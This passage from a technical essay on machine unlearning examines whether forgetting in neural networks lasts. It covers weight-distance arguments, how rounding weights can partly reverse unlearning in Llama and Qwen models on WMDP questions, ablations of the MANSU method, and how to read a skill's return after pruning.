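| Noise | 100 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 89.6 |

One pass with noise left less to recover than a hundred passes with weight decay, but it lowered test accuracy by about three points. Some of the forgotten information, or at least some advantage on those images, still remained. The approach also needs careful tuning. A method that directly maximised distance was among the most durable on ResNet-18, but was no longer durable on the larger ResNet-34 with the same settings.

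The method adds noise throughout the network without trying to find the weights that hold the forget set, yet its forgetting lasts better than that of methods that train directly on the forget images. As with the ℓ1 penalty, fine-tuning rebuilds only what the retain set supports. Forgetting can therefore last without localization, so lasting forgetting isn't evidence that a method found the right weights. That applies to LACUNA too, where changes confined to the known location generally outlasted other methods' changes.

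Moving the weights a long way can't by itself make forgetting durable, because reordering the neurons in each layer also moves them a long way, and relearning would be just as fast afterwards. Distance probably predicts durability because these particular methods move the weights by damaging or rebuilding what they stored.

If the distance a network moves in weight space is a good guide to how lasting its forgetting is, random pruning followed by fine-tuning should produce more lasting forgetting than magnitude pruning at the same sparsity. Zeroing a random fifth of the weights, one of the methods Siddiqui and colleagues tried, moves the network by about √0.2, or 45%, of the length of its weight vector. Zeroing the smallest fifth moves it by only about 7% if the weights follow a bell curve. More lasting forgetting after random pruning would not suggest that the randomly chosen weights had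 stored the forget set.

### Changes too small to survive rounding

Rounding a model's weights can also reverse forgetting, without any training. Companies often round the weights of language models to compress them before release, and a common format allows only 16 values for each weight. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, measured how much several unlearning methods changed individual weights in an eight-billion-weight Llama model. The typical change was between 47 and 828 times smaller than the gap between neighbouring values, so most weights should round to the same value as before unlearning.

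Sadhu and colleagues argue that this happens because the update is spread over billions of weights. A tiny adjustment to each weight can change the model's answers, but rounding the weights erases these adjustments. A method that changes fewer weights can change each one more without ruining performance on the retain set.

The argument is incomplete because some weights lie close to a rounding boundary. Suppose an update should move each of 1,000 weights by a thousandth of the gap between adjacent rounded values. About 999 will round back to their old values, but on average one will cross a boundary and move a whole gap. The total movement is the same as without rounding, though noisier. A diffuse update can therefore survive rounding if its effect is the sum of many small contributions.

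This may be why the measured reversals are mostly small. On biology questions from WMDP, rounding raised the Llama model's accuracy from 26% to 31% after gradient ascent but lowered it from 44.3% to 42.3% after NPO. A few reversals were large. On cybersecurity questions, rounding raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 27% to 40% after SimNPO. For gradient ascent on the same model and questions, the paper's tables are inconsistent, with a rise of 1.7 points in one and 23.3 in another.

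Sadhu and colleagues' own method, MANSU, trains only the five feed-forward layers with the largest estimated effect on the forget answers, then enlarges any change that rounding would otherwise erase. The next table shows the results of removing or replacing parts of MANSU. The original model scored 76.3% on the forget questions and 60.3% on the general knowledge test MMLU.

| Version | Forget accuracy | Change after rounding | MMLU |
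|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.0 | −4.0 | 57.3 |
| Without enlarging small changes | 51.3 | −0.8 | 47.1 |
| Random selection of the same size | 50.0 | −2.4 | 47.0 |
| Lowest-ranked layers | 55.1 | +2.8 | 45.1 |

Concentrated changes seem to last even when the layers are chosen at random. Choosing the layers by their effect gave more forgetting and less general damage, which is some evidence that location matters. But there was only one random selection, and the test Sadhu and colleagues describe had 100 forget questions, so four points is four answers.

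The enlargement would also have multiplied nearly every change by about 28 or more, because thirty training steps at the reported learning rate can move a weight by roughly 0.00003, while the minimum change was 0.00084. Surprisingly, general knowledge was better after the enlargement than before it, and this result needs replication.

Even if the result holds up, the selected layers may not store the knowledge. Three of the five are the model's last three layers, and none is among the early layers where Guo and colleagues found that a similar Llama model retrieves athletes' sports. Editing late layers could block the answer without removing the knowledge.

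Rounding is a weak test of pruning because the 16 values include exactly zero, so a pruned weight stays zero. Forgetting that survives rounding may still be undone by further training. Siddiqui and colleagues' image networks showed no recovery from rounding until the format was so coarse that the networks failed altogether, but many of them recovered the forgotten images with a little training.

### Interpreting a return

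A skill can return after pruning because a copy survived, because the network kept features that make the skill easy to learn, or because the new training data taught it from the beginning. These explanations predict different results:

| What was left after pruning | Training on the retain set alone | Training on part of the forget set | Speed compared with the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
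| A copy, or knowledge cut off from the output | The skill may return | Other forgotten items may return too | Much faster |
| Useful features that the retain set also teaches | No return | Other items improve only if they follow from the lessons | About the same |
| Nothing relevant | No return | Other items improve only if they follow from the lessons | The same or slower |

A pruned language model that has lost the names of cities may relearn them quickly because it still knows about countries and grammar. The retrained model has learned the same useful features from the retain set, so comparing how fast the two models relearn removes the contribution of those features. Any leftover information, meaning features that only the forget set could have taught, should still give the pruned model a head start.

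A fair comparison also requires the same mask on both models, because a smaller network may learn anything more slowly. Damage to a network's general ability to learn would also slow relearning, even if the forgotten knowledge were still there. Some researchers now aim for slow relearning directly, so they need to rule out this kind of damage. The method in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly mixes the trained weights with random ones, and enough repetitions would leave the network effectively untrained. Timing how fast such a model learns an unrelated new task would show how much of the delay is specific to the forget set.

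The pruning method also affects the speed. Take a neuron with one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, which contributes a × b × x to the output for a positive input x. The slope of this contribution is b × x with respect to a and a × x with respect to b. If pruning sets only b to zero, the slope with respect to b is still a × x, so a single training step can start to restore the neuron unless a mask holds b at zero. If pruning sets both weights to zero, both slopes are zero and the neuron can't recover through ordinary training. A skill that returns after whole neurons are removed must therefore rely on other neurons.

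When a pruned skill returns after hundreds of training steps, this shows only that the remaining weights could learn it, not that other neurons had been doing the same job all along. Self-repair happens without any training, so it shows that a backup route was already in place.

Measuring relearning time after removing each of two groups of neurons alone, and then both together, could reveal a dependency between them. Suppose a network regains a skill in 20 steps after losing either group but needs 400 after losing both, the same number the retrained model needs with those neurons removed. Either group alone would then have been enough to preserve most of the skill. If the network still needed only 20 steps after losing both, most of what it needed to rebuild the skill must have been elsewhere.
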